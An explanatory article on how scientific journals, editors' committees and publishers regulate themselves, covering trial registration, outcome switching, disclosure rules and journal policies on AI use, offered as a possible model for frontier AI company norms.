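# Professional self-regulation by scientific bodies as a model for frontier AI norms

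## What is professional self-regulation, and who practises it in science?

Professional self-regulation is the practice by which members of an occupation, or the institutions they run, make and enforce rules for their own conduct without a state regulator. It is common in science. In most countries, editors, publishers and scholarly associations, rather than government agencies, decide who counts as the author of a paper and when a journal must withdraw one. Since 2023 they have also written rules on how researchers may use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly without a law requiring them to. Over the same period, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have governed themselves largely through promises they drafted. Whether science is a good model for those companies depends on the details of how its self-regulation works.

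Self-regulation differs from state regulation by degree. ALRC's *Regulatory forms*, part of an Australian Law Reform Commission review of media classification, distinguishes four levels of government involvement. Under self-regulation, an industry writes the rules and is solely responsible for enforcing them. Under quasi-regulation, the government pressures businesses to comply but passes no formal rule. Under co-regulation, the industry writes and runs the rules, and legislation backs their enforcement. For example, Australian broadcasters draft codes for radio and television, and a statutory authority monitors the codes and takes up unresolved complaints. Direct regulation is legislation, as with the classification of films. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, uses the term more broadly, for everything from private arrangements without legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces.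 The narrower sense is more useful for science, where it matters a great deal who enforces the rules.

Real cases are hard to place on the scale. Australian advertisers have run their own code of ethics since 1998, but the ALRC says this could equally be called quasi-regulation, because governments might have legislated if the code had not existed, and still might. Science also mixes self-regulation with law. All Dutch universities and research institutes have adopted a common code of conduct for research integrity, which *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* treats as the anchor of scientific self-regulation in the Netherlands. In the United States, laws govern how institutions investigate suspected misconduct and what they may tell a journal about it.

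### The bodies and what each controls

A learned society is a membership body of scholars in one field, such as a mathematical union. It controls its membership and prizes, often runs journals, and can issue a code of conduct. It has little power over researchers who neither join nor submit papers. Publishers, which may be commercial firms, societies or universities, own the journals. They control submission systems and can set one policy for hundreds of journals. Editors decide what each journal publishes.

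In computer science, conferences review and publish much of the research that would go to journals in other fields. Their programme chairs choose from papers submitted by a fixed annual deadline, and a rejected author may wait months for a comparable venue. Preprint servers host manuscripts before peer review. Their moderators decide who may post and which papers are in scope, but do not certify that a paper is correct.

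Editors' committees publish advice but do not decide on papers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a small working group that meets once a year and funds its own work. Its members are the US National Library of Medicine, the World Association of Medical Editors (a broader association that also issues its own guidance), and fourteen journals, including *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The group's main product is a set of Recommendations on how to conduct, report and publish medical research, which many other journals follow.

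The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) is a British charity that advises journals and publishers in every field and is funded mainly by members' subscriptions. *Unknows facts about COPE*, a critical blog post, quotes an early member, Wilmshurst, who remembers it as a forum for a few medical editors. Most of its money now comes from large publishers it advises, which enrol every journal they own. COPE can put members on probation or expel them (COPE, 2019), but it has no power over non-members.

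COPE has gone back and forth on how much its rules should resemble law. It introduced a Code of Conduct in 2004 and later replaced it with looser "Core Practices". COPE's *why the Code of Conduct for Journal Editors has been replaced* explained that the old name could sound "quasi legal", which was wrong for a body without statutory powers. *COPE Introduces Less Specific Member Rules* (2017), a commentary on the change in the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, borrowed a distinction from civil engineering. A standard is clear-cut and other rules or laws require people to follow it, while a manual of practice gives advice on how to do something well. The commentary considered COPE's documents to have mostly been manuals. In 2026 COPE brought back a mandatory Code of Conduct after members complained that the looser text was not clear enough. Its executive officer, Natalie Ridgway,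 still insisted that "COPE is not a regulator" in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026).

### Peer review, authorship and retraction

Three institutions carry out most of the day-to-day self-regulation in science. One is peer review, in which experts who are usually not on the journal's staff critically assess a manuscript. They advise the editor, but their advice is not binding. According to ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, a journal need not send a paper out for review or follow the reviewers' advice, and an editor may reject any article at any time before publication, even after accepting it.

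Authors receive credit for a paper and are also responsible for it. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria that every author must meet: a substantial contribution to the research, a part in drafting or critically revising the text, approval of the final version, and agreement to be accountable for every aspect of the work. The committee excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for whether text is accurate or original. The humans who submit the paper are responsible for all of it, including any passages a chatbot drafted.

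Retraction is a journal's public notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. COPE's definition, which the publisher MDPI reproduces in *Amending the Scientific Record*, covers articles with content or data so flawed that the conclusions cannot stand. MDPI adds that the purpose is to correct the literature, not to punish authors. A retraction can still hurt a career, but editors judge whether the paper is credible, while the author's employer judges whether anyone is to blame.

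### How advice becomes a condition

Most of what the committees publish is phrased as advice. For example, ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which is not legally binding, says that journals "should" have a policy on AI and "should" tell authors, reviewers and editors about it.

A professional rule gains force when a gatekeeper adopts it. A gatekeeper is a body that controls something others want and can attach conditions to it. Researchers need publications to get jobs, grants and promotion, so once a journal editor declines to consider papers that break a rule, it binds everyone who wants to publish there, including people who never agreed to it or helped write it. The editor can enforce the rule without a court order or proof of wrongdoing, because nobody is entitled to publication in a journal.

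The standard example comes from clinical trials. Researchers could leave a trial unpublished if they disliked the result, and readers would never learn that it had taken place. A public registry listing every trial from its start would reveal these unpublished trials, but registration was largely voluntary. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its member journals, then eleven, would consider a paper only if its trial had been registered. A company or hospital that might later want to publish in a leading journal therefore had to register its trial before it knew the result.

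Journals have the power to enforce these rules, though, and the ICMJE does not. For years the ICMJE kept a public list of journals that said they followed its Recommendations. It stopped in April 2025 because many of the listed journals did not follow them and it had no means of verifying their claims. Some were probably predatory journals, which charge fees, publish almost anything and advertise standards they do not apply. An author whom one editor turns away can usually find a less careful one. Conditions for publication therefore work best where authors badly want to publish in a particular journal and the alternatives set similar conditions.

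### Why compare journals with AI companies?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by such a company that no law requires it to make. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the main cases of self-regulation in the industry: the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers; individual companies' policies on when a model is too dangerous to train or release without further safeguards; the commitments that companies gave the White House in 2023; and the voluntary use of a risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) judged that self-regulation alone would likely be insufficient for frontier models, but granted that it could lay the groundwork for formal rules. The comparison with journals is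 attractive because in both settings the people who understand the work best are the people doing it, the technology changes faster than legislatures do, and outsiders cannot see much of the relevant conduct. Science also has decades of experience with codes, violations and penalties, much of it on public record. One worry is that a journal editor can reject an author's paper, whereas a developer that makes a promise about its own model may be the only party able to enforce it.

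Five questions bring out such differences, and they apply to both journal policies and corporate promises. They overlap with the questions Thomann (2017) asks in *The Notions of Regulation and Self-Regulation in Political Science* about what a regime regulates, who does the regulating, and how.

1. Who is covered? A journal's rule reaches the people who submit to that journal. A company's promise reaches that company, and a rival that never signed can carry on as before.
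2. What can anyone observe? An editor can look up a trial in a registry but cannot watch an author write. Surveys give some idea of how much goes unseen. According to the meta-analyses that *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* cites, 2% to 3% of researchers admit to recent fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, while the figure for having observed it among colleagues is 14% to 30%. The two numbers measure different things, since several people can witness one act, but they are a warning against relying on confession.
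3. Who checks? It may be the person bound by the rule, a colleague, an editor or an independent auditor. *Beyond Training*, which rates technical tools for governing AI models in use under four institutional arrangements, puts pure self-regulation last, largely because some of the tools mean little unless a trusted outsider certifies the results. Its definition leaves out industry schemes with independent auditors or accredited laboratories, which could score better.
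4. What is the penalty? In science it runs from a request for a correction, through desk rejection (the editor or conference chair turns the paper away without completing peer review), to retraction or a ban on submitting.
5. Who may change the rule? An author cannot amend a journal's policy on the eve of submission. A company that wrote its own commitment can generally rewrite it.

### When does a rule deter?

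The questions about checking and penalties combine into a simple condition. Let p be the probability that someone detects and punishes a violation, S the size of the penalty, and b the gain from breaking the rule. A self-interested actor will obey when

p × S > b.

The idea comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. So b is the gain over the best honest alternative, not the whole value of, say, publishing a paper. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the product on the left as a first approximation to the expected punishment. By this approximation, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain loss of $100.

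Here is an example with invented numbers. A journal requires authors to disclose their use of AI. An author estimates that not disclosing saves the equivalent of two days' work by avoiding explanations and reviewers' suspicion. If the journal finds out, it rejects the paper and the author loses thirty days. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 days, which is less than the two days saved, so the author does better by not disclosing. If the journal doubles either the chance of detection to 10% or the penalty to sixty days, the expected penalty rises to three days and disclosure becomes the better choice.

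Raising the chance of detection and raising the penalty are equivalent remedies in theory, but not in practice. *Five Things About Deterrence*, a summary of criminological research from the US National Institute of Justice, concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment. Severe penalties for minor offences also leave little to deter serious ones. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand. Similarly, a journal that banned authors for life over an undisclosed grammar check would have no harsher penalty left for fabricated data. But certainty costs money, and Stigler considers the expense of enforcement the decisive reason no society enforces its rules completely. Editors with small budgets and unpaid reviewers face the same constraint.

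False accusations change the sum as well. Stigler observes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because obedience no longer protects anyone. Suppose the journal wrongly punishes an honest author with probability q. The honest author then expects to lose q × S, and what deters is only the difference between the two risks:

(p − q) × S > b.

In the invented case with p at 10%, if the journal's detection software also leads it to reject 4% of honest authors, the left-hand side falls from 3 days to (0.10 − 0.04) × 30 = 1.8 days, and authors again gain by staying silent. An unreliable detector can therefore weaken deterrence even if it helps the journal catch more offenders.

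The condition describes an actor who calculates, but most people have other motives too. Tyler (1990), in *Why People Obey the Law*, found that people comply more because they see the authorities as legitimate and generally fair than because they fear punishment. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that threats can even undermine people's own commitment to the rules. This work concerns citizens and legal authorities, and may not fully apply to authors and editors. Still, *Prevalence of responsible research practices among academics in The Netherlands* lists similar influences that earlier writers have proposed for researchers, including attachment to scientific norms, fair distribution of rewards, and support from mentors.

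Colleagues' behaviour probably matters too. In a laboratory where everyone declares their chatbot use, a newcomer will do the same without thinking much about p or S. Where nobody declares it, doing so can look like an admission of guilt, which raises b for everyone.

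## Did journal editors' rules work before AI?

Medical editors were setting conditions for publication long before chatbots existed. Their best-known rule requires clinical trials to be registered. Researchers have checked compliance many times, so the rule gives a fair idea of what editors can and cannot achieve.

The rule was a response to trials going unpublished. Suppose a company tests a drug in five trials, and the drug beats a placebo in two of them. If the company publishes only those two, doctors will overestimate the drug, even if every sentence in both papers is true. In ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration*, the September 2004 statement that announced the rule, the editors admitted that journals contributed to the problem, because editors, like researchers, are most enthusiastic about positive results. They thought results that threatened someone's financial interests were particularly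 likely to stay hidden.

### The 2005 deadline

Few people had acted on the idea of registration. Calls for it had been growing since the 1980s, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials. A 1997 US law already required registration of drug trials, but only those testing whether a treatment worked against a serious or life-threatening condition.

The editors went much further. To stay eligible for publication in the member journals, anyone starting a trial after 1 July 2005 had to register it by the time the first patient enrolled. Researchers with trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. The rule applied to surgery, devices and behavioural treatments as well as drugs, but exempted early trials that mainly test how toxic a drug is or how the body processes it.

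The registry had to be free to read, searchable, open to everyone and run by a non-profit organisation, with some way of checking the entries. The editors knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine had set up in 2000 under the 1997 law. So the editors' rule, though private, relied on a registry that the government had already built.

The editors' rule had a large and fast effect on trial registration. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that the registry grew by 73%, from 13,153 entries on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. Most of the increase came just before and after the 13 September deadline. The number of organisations registering trials nearly tripled, from 667 to 1,969.

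Editors were among several groups pressing for registration that year. Newspapers had reported undisclosed safety problems with the antidepressant Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx, Congress was considering a bill, and the World Health Organization was working on a common standard. But only the editors had set a mid-September deadline.

The kinds of trial registered also suggest that the editors' rules caused the increase. The 1997 law covered companies' trials only if they were run under a formal application to the US drug regulator. In May, 4% of the companies' registered trials were not run under such an application, compared with 45% of the treatment trials they added over the summer. Universities, foundations and similar bodies increased their registrations of such trials from 273 to 4,825, and about half of the trials they added took place outside the United States.

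Much of the spike behind the 73% figure was a one-time backlog, because the September deadline applied to trials that had already begun. The count also leaves out unregistered trials. Zarin and colleagues said they could not judge compliance with the editors' policy without knowing how many trials existed in total.

### Why researchers complied

A favourable paper in *The Lancet*, *JAMA* or the *New England Journal of Medicine* can make a researcher's reputation or help to sell a drug. All eleven member journals also made the same announcement on the same day, so researchers with unregistered trials had to turn to lower-ranked journals. If *JAMA* had acted alone, they could have gone to *The Lancet* instead, and *JAMA* would have lost good papers.

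Registration also took little work compared with what it protected, since researchers only had to fill in a form. Before the deadline, sponsors had worried about the paperwork and about competitors learning from an entry what a company was testing. *Clinical trial registration*, the committee's 2007 review of the policy, described "much angst" about the burden and the effect on competition, but called the response overwhelming.

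Most important for enforcement, a breach was easy to see. An editor needed only a registration number and two dates: the day the researchers registered the trial and the day the first patient enrolled. Readers and rivals could look up the same record. In terms of the deterrence condition, detection was close to certain for any editor who checked, and checking took almost no effort.

In May 2005, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues complained on the committee's behalf, in *Update on Trials Registration*, that some drug companies were entering phrases such as "investigational drug" in the registry where the drug's name should be. They adopted a list of twenty items that every entry had to contain and warned that uninformative answers would not count. Merck had used such phrases in 120 of its 132 entries. By October, Zarin and colleagues found one in only one of Merck's 184 entries, but GlaxoSmithKline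 still had them in 21% of its entries and Pfizer in 11%.

Companies were less forthcoming about the primary outcome, the main result used to judge whether a trial succeeded. The editors wanted it, but the registry let companies leave the field blank. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 new trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues graded 657 entries by the ten largest drug companies and found that only 31% gave both a specific measure and when researchers would take it, as in "mortality from any cause at 30 days". If an entry says only "tolerability", researchers can decide later what they meant.

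### What the 2007 law added

In September 2007 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which widened the legal duty to register. The editors' rule had then been in force for two years. Zarin (2016), describing the regulation that eventually implemented the Act, noted that its registration requirements reflected experience with the editors' policy.

A table by Zarin (2018) compares the two rules. The editors' rule covers any kind of treatment, while the legal rule covers only drugs, biological products and devices that the US regulator oversees, and excludes the earliest trials. The legal rule also allows sponsors to register up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, so a company can comply with the law and still register too late to publish in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

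The Act's main addition was a duty to report results. The editors could make a company reveal that a trial existed, but not how it turned out. Sponsors must now normally post summary results within a year of collecting the data for the primary outcome, with extra time for products that are not yet approved. The duty also covers sponsors who never meant to publish. Journals can't enforce rules on these sponsors, because a journal can only refuse a paper that someone wants to submit.

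The editors deserve credit for most of the 2005 jump in registration, for the reasons already given, and probably for much of the growth over the next two years. *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007) reports a total of 36,249 registered trials in May 2007, before the Act passed. That works out at roughly 700 new trials a month after October 2005, compared with about 200 a month over the registry's first five years. The comparison is crude, but a one-off backlog would not produce the higher rate.

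The total later passed 189,000, but not all of that can be credited to journals. After 2007, the law and the journals were pushing many of the same people in the same direction. Other countries also passed laws, and research funders added their own conditions. The totals alone cannot show how much each contributed.

### Late registration

Registering a trial is useful only if it happens before the results are in, because a researcher who registers afterwards can describe whatever trial the data support.

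In 2009, Mathieu and colleagues reported in *JAMA* on whether researchers had properly registered their trials. They searched the registries for 323 randomised trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Reports of these trials had appeared in 2008 in the ten general medical journals and the specialty journals with the highest impact factors (a score based on citations). Of the 323 trials, 147 (45.5%) had an adequate entry, meaning one that the researchers made before the trial ended and that clearly named the primary outcome. Another 89 (27.6%) had no entry, 45 (13.9%) had one made only after the trial ended, 39 (12%) had one with a missing or unclear primary outcome, and 3 had one that was both late and unclear.

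These numbers, which look terrible for a three-year-old rule, don't cleanly measure how the ICMJE journals behaved, because the sample included many specialty journals outside the committee. Some of the trials were also old. A team that finished a study in 2004 and registered it by September 2005 would have met the editors' deadline but would count as late here.

Later studies suggest improvement, though not full compliance. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* examined ten leading specialty journals belonging to learned societies. Ten percent of the trials they published were unregistered, and nearly a quarter of the rest were registered late, mostly so late that the researchers could already have seen data on the primary outcome. The unregistered trials reported favourable findings more often.

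*Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (February 2026) traced 176 trials that researchers had sent to that journal between 2019 and 2021 after breaking the rule by not registering them properly in advance. Most were registered late, typically by about six months. *The BMJ* published one, and other journals published 154, usually within about a year. Of these 155 papers, 96 appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations, and only 24 openly acknowledged the registration problem.

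*The BMJ* rejects most submissions, so it may have turned down some of these papers for reasons other than registration. Still, the penalty for these authors seems to have been mild: some delay and publication in a less prestigious journal. The top journals enforce the rule strictly, but journals one or two tiers below enforce it much less, even when they say they apply it.

In January 2026 the ICMJE changed its wording on when trials must be registered. ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials* now requires registration at or before "first patient consent for enrollment", where the older text said "first patient enrollment". Patients usually sign a consent form before screening. If the first patient signs on 1 March and enrols on 15 March, a team that registers on 10 March would have met the old deadline but would miss the new one.

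The same revision also weakened the wording on trial registration. The previous text, which *Shoulder Arthroplasty Trials Are Infrequently Registered* quotes, stated that the ICMJE "requires" registration and recommends that all other medical editors require it too. The new text only recommends that editors require it. Citeline's *January 2026 Disclosure Roundup* (2026), a bulletin on trial disclosure rules, pointed out the change. ICMJE (2026) listed registration among the revised sections but didn't explain the new wording. The change is odd, since registration is the committee's most successful rule, but it may not matter much in practice, because the text still warns authors that an unregistered trial risks being inadmissible to "our journals" and tells editors to explain any exception in print.

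### Outcomes that changed on the way to publication

Suppose researchers test a useless drug on twenty unrelated outcomes, and count a result as significant if chance alone would produce it 5% of the time. The chance that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researchers can choose the main outcome afterwards, they can usually report a success. Registries record planned outcomes in advance to prevent this, but that works only if somebody compares the registry with the paper.

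Mathieu and colleagues compared the registered and published primary outcomes of 147 adequately registered trials. In 46 of them (31%), the two differed in some way. The researchers could tell whether the change favoured a statistically significant result in only 23 cases, and in 19 of those it did. The sample is small, but honest mistakes ought to be split more evenly between changes that favour significant results and changes that don't.

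Six years later, a team at Oxford tried to get such discrepancies corrected as they appeared. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. Four of the five journals had announced the registration rule in 2004. The team compared each paper with the trial's original protocol or, if no protocol was public, with its registry entry. They judged the papers against CONSORT, reporting guidelines that all five journals were listed as endorsing. CONSORT lets researchers change outcomes if they say so in the paper, so the team counted declared changes as correct.

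Undeclared changes were common. The papers correctly reported 76% of planned primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. In 58 trials (87%), the team found enough problems to write to the journal.

| Journal | Trials checked | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
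| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2, online |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The editors' replies were mostly unwelcoming. The *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and said that it lacked the space to report every outcome and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. *JAMA* objected that the letters were repetitive and short on detail, and considered registry errors mainly the responsibility of those who run the registry. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters after an average of 150 days, usually with a reply from the trial's authors, but its editors gave no opinion.

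*Annals* posted all five letters online, then published an unsigned critique of the project. The editors argued that researchers often have good reasons to depart from a plan, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They told readers not to treat the team's assessments as accurately reflecting a trial's quality. *The BMJ* issued a formal correction to one trial. *Annals* corrected one paper's statement about access to its protocol and later began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, which the editors said they had already planned to do.

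The editors had a point about severity. One undeclared secondary outcome could prompt a letter, so the 87% figure does not mean that 87% of the papers misled anyone about whether a treatment works. Thirteen of the 67 trials left out a planned primary outcome, a more worrying but much rarer failure. Goldacre and colleagues were also a party to the dispute they were judging.

The journals' specific arguments were weak, though. A shortage of space does not easily explain the omissions, because the papers reported many unplanned outcomes. Checking a single trial took the Oxford team between one and seven hours, which is a lot to expect of an interested reader. The *New England Journal of Medicine* sent reporters a list of supposed errors in the team's work, but in one objection the journal confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The team acknowledged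 two coding mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

Journals were firm about registration but relaxed about switched outcomes, partly because comparing outcomes takes hours and some clinical judgement, while comparing dates takes a minute. Rejecting an unregistered trial is also a private judgement on the author, made before publication, whereas printing a letter about switched outcomes requires an editor to admit publicly that the journal's own checks failed. No one above the editor can insist that the letter be printed.

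### Promises about data and money

Outcome switching is tedious to detect, but the documents needed to check for it are often public. Editors also have rules about things they can barely observe, and for those they depend largely on what authors tell them.

Since July 2018 the ICMJE has required every clinical trial report to state whether the researchers will share individual patients' data, but it does not require them to share. Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, read the statements in 487 trial reports in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 334 (69%), the researchers said they would share. Two data sets, both from the same trial, were freely available on a journal's website. Another 89 papers promised to place the data in a named repository, where outsiders could apply for access, and the team found the data for 17.

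Some of that gap has an innocent explanation. About half of the 72 papers with no data in the repository had set a condition for sharing, such as a waiting period or approval of the drug, and their authors may have shared the data later. The results of a smaller study of surgical journals are harder to excuse. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* reports requests for data from 65 trials published before the policy and 65 published after it. Two requests in each group succeeded. Five of the later papers had offered data on request, but requests to their authors got no reply.

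*Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* observed that the ICMJE had no system for monitoring whether anyone shared data, and that one of its fourteen member journals had no data-sharing policy on its website in 2019. An author who promised data and never shared it ran little risk, because the paper was already published.

Conflicts of interest are even harder to check, because editors cannot see authors' finances. In the United States, however, drug and device companies report their payments to doctors to a federal database, Open Payments, which researchers can compare with what doctors declare. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* made this comparison for 247 American physicians who had written papers on pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The database showed payments of more than $100 to 149 of them. Of those, 28 had declared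 a conflict, 20 had made no statement, and 101 had stated that they had no conflict.

Learned societies also have trouble with undisclosed payments to members of their own committees. In *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023) found that 81 of the 149 doctors who wrote treatment guidelines for the American Academy of Ophthalmology and declared nothing to disclose had payments on record.

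Not all of these doctors were hiding something. Many of the undeclared sums in the implant study were under $1,000, and a doctor may sincerely think a conference dinner has no bearing on a paper. But disclosure rules are supposed to keep authors from making that judgement themselves. The mismatches were discovered only because the companies had to file their own record of the payments. An editor who had only the author's form would have had no reason to doubt it.

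## What rules on AI use did journals adopt, and how?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journal editors soon had to regulate another kind of conduct they could not see. Most journals settled on two rules. They do not credit AI systems as authors, and their disclosure rule lets authors and reviewers use AI if they say so. Editors agreed about authorship within a month, but nearly four years later they still disagree about what authors have to disclose.

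### A month of editorials

In January 2023, *Nature*'s news staff counted at least four papers and preprints that listed ChatGPT as an author, including an editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice* and a preprint about the chatbot's performance on the US medical licensing exam. Others used it to write quickly. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, relayed a report that a radiologist in Tennessee had produced 16 articles with ChatGPT in four months, five of which had already appeared in four journals.

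The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) responded on 20 January by recommending that chatbots should not be authors and that authors should say when they had used one. On 24 January *Nature* announced two rules for all Springer Nature journals. The journals would not accept a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as a credited author, because a program cannot be accountable for the work as an author is. Researchers who used one should document it in the methods or acknowledgements.

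*Science* went further. On 26 January its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, wrote that papers in the *Science* journals could not contain any text, figures or images produced by ChatGPT or other AI tools. He would treat a violation as scientific misconduct, just like plagiarism or doctored images. At the end of the month, *JAMA*'s editors published a policy much closer to *Nature*'s.

On 13 February COPE (2023) joined WAME and *JAMA* in a short position statement. COPE argued that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. They are also not legal entities, so they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Authors who use AI to write, make images, or collect or analyse data must disclose which tool they used and how, in the methods section or a similar one. Authors remain liable for any breach of publication ethics,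 even in passages that a tool produced.

Editors could move this fast because they needed nobody's consent. They could set a rule by publishing an editorial or adding a paragraph to the instructions to authors, and smaller journals could point to COPE or WAME instead of writing their own rules.

### *Science* drops its ban

The ban at *Science* lasted less than ten months. On 16 November 2023 Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, announced that authors could use AI tools if they disclosed it in the cover letter and the acknowledgements, and gave the tool, its version and the full prompt in the methods.

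A ban of this kind is hard to enforce and burdens researchers who obey it. Catherine Gao, a lung specialist at Northwestern University, tested whether reviewers could tell ChatGPT's abstracts from real ones, and told The Hospitalist that they found it "surprisingly difficult". She also thought the tools could make publishing fairer for researchers who are not native English speakers. One such researcher, Milton Pividori of the University of Colorado, said he spent much more time on structure and grammar than native speakers do. If editors can't detect violations, the burden falls mostly on people who obey the ban, including some with the strongest reasons to want help.

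Pividori and his colleague Casey Greene also saw why editors insist on human responsibility. They had built software that revises manuscripts with a language model, and they used it on their own paper about the software. It added a statement that the model had been fine-tuned on manuscripts from the same field. They had not done this, though it would have been sensible.

The ICMJE had already announced in May 2023 that researchers could use AI to write and revise papers if they described the use in both the cover letter and the paper. WAME's revised advice recommended that authors supply all the prompts they had used to generate new text or analysis. The Publication Plan's *ICMJE recommendations update 2024* reports that in January 2024 the ICMJE told authors to disclose help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with data or figures in the methods. The ICMJE also required reviewers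 to ask the journal's permission before using AI. COPE had told authors to report writing help in the methods, so the two most influential advisory bodies now disagreed on where to disclose it.

For a 2024 study in *The BMJ*, Ganjavi and colleagues checked the websites of the 100 largest publishers and 100 highly ranked journals in May 2023 and again that October. They found guidance on generative AI at 87% of the journals but only 24% of the publishers. Nearly all of the guidance ruled out AI authors (98% for journals, 96% for publishers), and only one journal explicitly prohibited using AI to generate a manuscript. The guidance was much less consistent on disclosure. Only 43% of the journals with guidance gave specific criteria for it, and twelve journals had rules that contradicted their publisher's.

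### The ICMJE's new section

Until January 2026, the ICMJE dealt with AI only in passing, in its sections on authorship and peer review. It then added a Section V on AI, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors (ICMJE, 2026).

The principles at the start of the section repeat the ban on AI authors and add that references should not cite a chatbot as an author. Because AI tools may reproduce other people's work without attribution, ICMJE makes humans responsible for finding and citing the proper sources, getting permission where needed, and making sure the text is not plagiarised.

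The main duty for reviewers and editors is confidentiality. A submitted manuscript is a private communication from its authors, so nobody handling it should upload it to an AI system that might not keep it confidential unless the authors explicitly agree. The duty to disclose AI use is also wider than in 2023, applying to editors, publishers and reviewers as well as authors, at every stage from preparing a manuscript to reviewing it. Each should state which tool they used and for what purpose.

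The committee advises journals to have an AI policy that adheres to these principles, which contain no exemption for minor uses. Read literally, the principles would require an author to declare that a chatbot had fixed a few commas. Few journals go that far, and several large publishers have since set different thresholds for disclosure.

### The revisions of late 2026

Two large publishers changed their rules on the same day, 10 September 2026. In a press release, *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance to support responsible AI*, the company announced that it would look less at whether someone had used AI than at how they had used it and how much risk that created. It sorts uses into three groups:

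- Lower-risk uses include improving language, cleaning data and structuring comments.
- Uses that can influence interpretation or evaluation, such as suggesting methods or helping to interpret results, need more oversight and transparency.
- Uses that replace accountable human judgement remain forbidden. Examples are generating a paper's conclusions or handing a peer review over to an AI tool.

According to Blake (2026), in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*, the new framework replaced a blanket exemption for using AI to polish language. Springer Nature now recommends that authors disclose even this use.

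Oxford University Press, the other publisher, had surveyed more than 2,600 researchers and found that 74% were unclear about what AI use they should disclose. Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026) reports that the press now expects book and article authors to disclose any "significant" use. That word alone probably won't help many of the 74%, because they were already unsure which uses are significant.

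The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, which belongs to a learned society, adopted stricter rules in October. Its policy, BJPS (2026), strongly discourages authors from using AI to produce arguments, examples or summaries of other people's work, or even to make their prose more readable. The editors call the policy precautionary. They expect to change it as philosophers' opinions become more settled, and think that in the meantime it is less risky to be too restrictive than too permissive.

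Several Chinese journals went further and refused AI-assisted writing altogether. Zhong (钟, 2026) collected their announcements in *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行* ("Several journals refuse AI involvement in writing manuscripts, even polishing"). On 15 October the editors of *Wutaishan Research* (《五台山研究》) said they would reject any paper generated, rewritten, polished or translated with AI. They complained of submissions with empty content, altered quotations, invented references and made-up historical facts. The three journals of Shenyang Normal University stopped accepting AI-written or AI-polished papers "for now" because more and more authors were using AI without saying so. The *Youth Journal* (《青年学报》) did the same and said it welcomed papers that authors had made by hand. These journals are not typical of China, though. Zhong notes that other journals there had earlier barred authors from using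 AI to produce a paper's framework or main ideas but allowed it for polishing, literature searches and data work.

The University Press Charter followed in November. According to *Facing Uncertainty, University Press 'Charter' Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing* (Albanese, 2026), seven presses, led by those of Cambridge and Bristol, founded it after British and North American institutions held discussions over the summer. Lord (2026) posted the launch announcement on 12 November in *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing*. It gave the number of signatories as 108, from 26 countries. AUPresses (2026), the association that hosts the charter, put the number at 138, from 31 countries.

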